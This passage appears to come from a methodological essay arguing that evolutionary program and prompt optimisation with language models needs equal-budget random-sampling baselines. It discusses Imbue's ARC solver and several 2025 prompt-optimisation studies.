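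Repeated attempts alone could account for much of the success on the ARC puzzles, because a solver can use the worked examples to reject most wrong programs without knowing the answer. If a model writes a correct program for some puzzle 5% of the time, then 16 independent attempts, the most that Imbue's system allows, give a 56% chance of at least one correct program. Gideoni and colleagues note that many of the best methods for these puzzles work this way, generating a large set of programs and picking the best.

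Evolution may still help here. Imbue's system shows the model its parent program's output with the wrong cells highlighted, which gives it much more information than a score would. The system's fitness measure gives 90% of the weight to the worked examples, 7% to a second model's judgement of whether the rule extends to the new grid, and 3% to simplicity.

A suitable control would use the same model, fitness measure, stopping rule and two final answers per puzzle, but generate every program independently. It should have the same budget of $2.42 to $8.71 per puzzle, which would pay for more than 16 programs if independent prompts are shorter. A second control would refine each program using its own errors, without a population. The results would be evidence that the evolutionary part helps only if the full method beat both controls.

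### Random baselines for prompts

The same controls apply when researchers evolve prompts. For the blind version, they generate many prompts with a language model from the same task description, score them all on the same questions and keep the best. *promptolution* (2025), a software toolkit for prompt optimisation, can generate such prompts for an optimiser's starting pool. Spending the optimiser's full budget on scoring that pool would make it a baseline.

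Many prompts also include worked examples, and the toolkit offers two ways to choose them at random. Random selection draws one set of examples, while random search draws several sets and keeps the best. These methods correspond to taking a single random draw and taking the best of many in architecture search. A study that reports only random selection uses the weaker baseline.

*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) compared a random walk through rewritten prompts with beam search, which keeps the best few candidates at each step. Beam search consistently did better on the development questions that guided it, but the gains did not always carry over to the test questions. Choosing prompts by their development scores biases those scores, so the comparison with random search needs the test scores. The searches were also very small, with a random walk of five steps and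 a beam that kept two prompts for two rounds.

Comparing guided optimisers with one another doesn't show whether any of them beats plain sampling. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) compares its evolutionary method with PromptWizard, OPRO and RL-Prompt, all of which use feedback. It limits OPRO and RL-Prompt to the same number of training evaluations as its own method, which is good practice, but leaves PromptWizard at its default settings. A win over these three could mean that the evolutionary method is good or that the others are weak. Comparing it with the best of an equal number of independently written prompts would help to tell which.
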